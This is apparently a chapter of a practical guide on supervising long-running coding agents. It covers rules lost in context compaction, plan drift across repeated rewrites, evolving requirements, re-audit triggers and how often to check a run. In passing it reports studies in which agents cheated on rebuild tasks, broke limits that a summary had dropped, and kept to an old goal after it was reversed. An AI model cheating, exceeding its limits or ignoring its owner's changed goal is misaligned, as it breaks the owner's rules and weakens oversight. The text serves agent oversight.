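A rule can get lost when the agent compacts its thread into a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what these summaries left out. Agents in the study had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

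Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.73, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. But the lost rules didn't explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary omitted only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what to build by looking at its files, but an instruction like "Don't touch the refund code" may exist only in the conversation.

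In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents broke their limits only when a shortened version of the conversation left those limits out. They broke none when they had the full conversation or a shortened version that kept the limits. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a coding agent that avoids part of the problem by keeping the original task unchanged whenever it summarizes the rest.

Codex's goal mode similarly protects the goal text by repeating it on every automatic turn, with an instruction to keep it intact. It doesn't protect answers the owner types during the run, so the owner should put any lasting decision in the goal text or in a file the goal text refers to.

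Repeating the goal doesn't guarantee that the agent will apply it correctly. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that no longer has its goal in view from one that has the goal but applies it to the wrong thing. The shop's agent could read "under 300 ms" on every turn and still apply it to the confirmation instead of the acknowledgement. The corrected `accept.sh` would catch that mistake.

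### Seventy plans from one brief

The risk grows when an agent repeatedly sets itself new subgoals. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for days. In each loop, a planner chooses a small piece of work, a developer writes it, and a tester examines a read-only copy of the result. All three are separate sessions of the same coding agent.

Running on Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the system built a first-person shooter from a written product specification. It had completed 70 loops by the time of the analysis, and people stepped in only to restore network or model access. The testers recorded 81 issues, and the system had closed 65 of them. Seventeen had reopened at some point because a later change broke something that had worked.

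The planner writes a new plan from the original specification and the latest test evidence instead of revising the previous one. It is instructed not to ask for the old plan or reconstruct it. A simple calculation shows why this is a good design.

Suppose that each time an agent rewrites its plan, it has a 98% chance of keeping a given requirement, independently of the other times. If each plan is a rewrite of the last one, and a lost requirement never returns, the chance that the requirement survives 70 rewrites is:

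```text
0.98 × 0.98 × … × 0.98  =  0.98⁷⁰  ≈  0.24
```

| Rewrites | Still in the plan if the agent copies the last plan | Still in the plan if the agent rereads the brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 35 | 49% | 98% |
| 70 | 24% | 98% |

If the shop's six requirements each had a 24% chance of surviving, an average of 1.5 would remain. An agent that rereads the brief makes as many mistakes but doesn't carry them into the next plan. If plan 12 omits the fraud rule, plan 13 still has a 98% chance of including it.

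Even with rereading, an average of 1.4 out of 70 plans would omit the fraud rule, and the chance that at least one does is 76%. In a loop where the plan omits the rule, the agent could break the fraud check, and the damage would stay in the code after the rule returned to later plans. The tests therefore have to cover the whole brief on every loop. Rereading also can't add a rule that the brief lacks, so the first audit still matters.

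The 98% is invented, and real losses are less regular. In Salle and colleagues' experiment, about 69% of the rules survived the first summary. At that rate, about 3% would have remained by the tenth, but 36% did. Loss rates evidently varied a lot between models and between rules. Long runs can also fail suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes agents that ran a simulated vending-machine business profitably in most runs but occasionally fell into a loop from which they rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly related to how full the model's context was.

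Yan and colleagues tested parts of their design on 45 smaller games, using GPT-5.5 and three loops per game. The full system scored 71.5 out of 100. Keeping the first plan for all three loops reduced the score to 63.4, and making new plans without the test evidence reduced it to 65.2. Simply telling Codex to continue for three passes scored 58.2. Plans evidently need to change as the work proceeds. None of these versions took the original specification away from the planner, so the experiment doesn't measure how much rereading the specification helps.

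The owner can get the same protection by adding a short clause to the goal:

```text
Before each new plan, reread this goal and the interview record. Write the
plan from them and the latest test results, not from the previous plan.
```

The interview record must include the owner's later decisions, or the agent will bring back requirements that the owner has dropped.

### When users add requirements as they go

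Users often discover what they want by trying the software. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) tests how well agents handle the new requirements that result. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks from 34 software projects. Each task starts with one request and adds requirements in stages, and everything already requested has to keep working.

Twelve models, all using Claude Code, did every task in three ways. In the first, the agent got all the requirements at the start and had one session to meet them. In the second, the requirements arrived progressively. In the third, a simulated user also reported failures, and the agent had up to two attempts per stage to correct them. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three.

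| Model | Everything at the start | Progressive requests | Progressive requests with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

I don't think this is a reason to avoid writing a thorough goal, because the agents with progressive requests also got more turns to work, and each new request directed their attention to something specific. An owner who knows all the requirements could give them to the agent at the start and still have it deliver and test them in stages.

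The benchmark also shows the limits of early planning. Of the 147 groups of requirements that came after the first request, 85 depended on new information from the user or on a discovery that nobody could have made from the earlier messages. A good interview might have brought out some of these sooner. But the benchmark's designers chose the requirements, so the proportion may differ in ordinary work.

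Corrections were less reliable than the averages suggest. After a stage failed and the agent received a report, the agent got everything requested so far working within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. When it fixed one requirement, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Of the requirements that had worked, 11.4% failed a later check, which is another reason to rerun the old tests after every repair.

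FeatureLoop's users only add requirements, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can remove behaviour that the user no longer wants, as the shop's agent must when the owner allows small orders to be confirmed immediately. Menon and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. When they reversed the goal in the instructions partway through a run without announcing the change, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. Codex does announce an edited goal, which should help, but the owner should still check that the agent's next plan reflects the change.

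### When to audit again

The owner doesn't need to repeat the whole audit whenever something changes. Four events justify repeating part of it.

| Trigger | Example from the shop | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the goal | The owner allows immediate confirmation of orders under $20 | Trace the new clause to the owner's decision, and look for conflicts with the old clauses |
| An assumption proves false | Saving an order takes over 300 ms for 10% of orders | Every clause that relied on the assumption, and whether the goal still serves the purpose |
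| The agent gets a new permission | It asks for live payment credentials to reproduce a late reply | What damage the agent could now do, and which rules depended on its not having access |
| The completion check changes | The engineer loosens `accept.sh` because it rejects a correct design | Whether the new check still fails on the old checkout and on a copy with the fraud check removed |

One change can trigger several of these. Allowing early confirmation of small orders contradicts the clause "Confirm every order, whatever its value, once its fraud check clears and not before." It also makes `accept.sh` wrong, because the script fails if the shop confirms any order before clearance. If the owner edits only the goal, the agent can't satisfy both the new goal and the script.

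A new permission is the easiest trigger to overlook, because the goal text stays the same. If the engineer gives back the live payment credentials for one test, the agent can charge real cards for the rest of the run unless someone revokes them. The agent doesn't need live credentials to test a late reply, because the simulated payment service can already produce one.

### How often to interrupt

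Constant supervision defeats the purpose of an unattended run, but if the agent is checked only at the end, most of the run can be wasted. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up from actions that each look plausible, so a final check may find it only after the agent has done a lot of work. But *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents often fail to notice their own mistakes and recover anyway, because tests and error messages expose the mistakes. Stopping an agent at every error would often interrupt it when it was about to fix the problem itself.

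Suppose a run goes off course about once every 50 hours, each hour off course costs $100 in wasted work and repairs, and each check costs $10 of the owner's time. On average, the problem starts halfway between two checks.

| Time between checks | Cost of checks per hour | Average waste per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $10.00 | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| 3 hours | $3.33 | $3.00 | $6.33 |
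| 10 hours | $1.00 | $10.00 | $11.00 |

With these invented figures, checking every hour is as wasteful as checking every ten hours. If the agent could do serious damage quickly, the owner should check more often or, preferably, remove the permission that allows it.

Allowing corrections in FeatureLoop increased the tokens used per run by 47.2%. Because more tasks succeeded, tokens per successful task rose by only about 18% compared with progressive requests alone, which is probably worthwhile for a checkout. The timing of messages may also matter. Success fell when Li and colleagues let two models ask questions throughout the work, whereas FeatureLoop's users sent their messages between the agent's responses. The experiments differ in other ways, but saving minor requests until the agent finishes a stage seems sensible.

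In *Long-running coding agents*, a developer's account of supervising several agents at once, Hall (2026) recommends short checkpoints that record what has changed, what the agent has verified, what remains and what is blocked. Hall also limits the time spent, the number of files touched and the number of approaches tried, and checks the run when the agent crosses a limit, without assuming it has failed. For example, an agent may reasonably spend 20 minutes on a slow test, but not on switching between two incompatible designs. If nobody can review the run without replaying the whole conversation, Hall splits it and starts a new task from the verified facts. For a small edit, that handover can take more work than the edit itself.

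The owner may also be asleep when the agent needs an answer. If the agent finds the stock problem at midnight and stops, the shop loses a night's work, even though most of the remaining tasks don't depend on the answer. The goal could instead require the agent to write down the question, leave the order-saving code alone and continue with the refund and packing-list clauses. The agent should stop completely only when everything left depends on the owner's decision.
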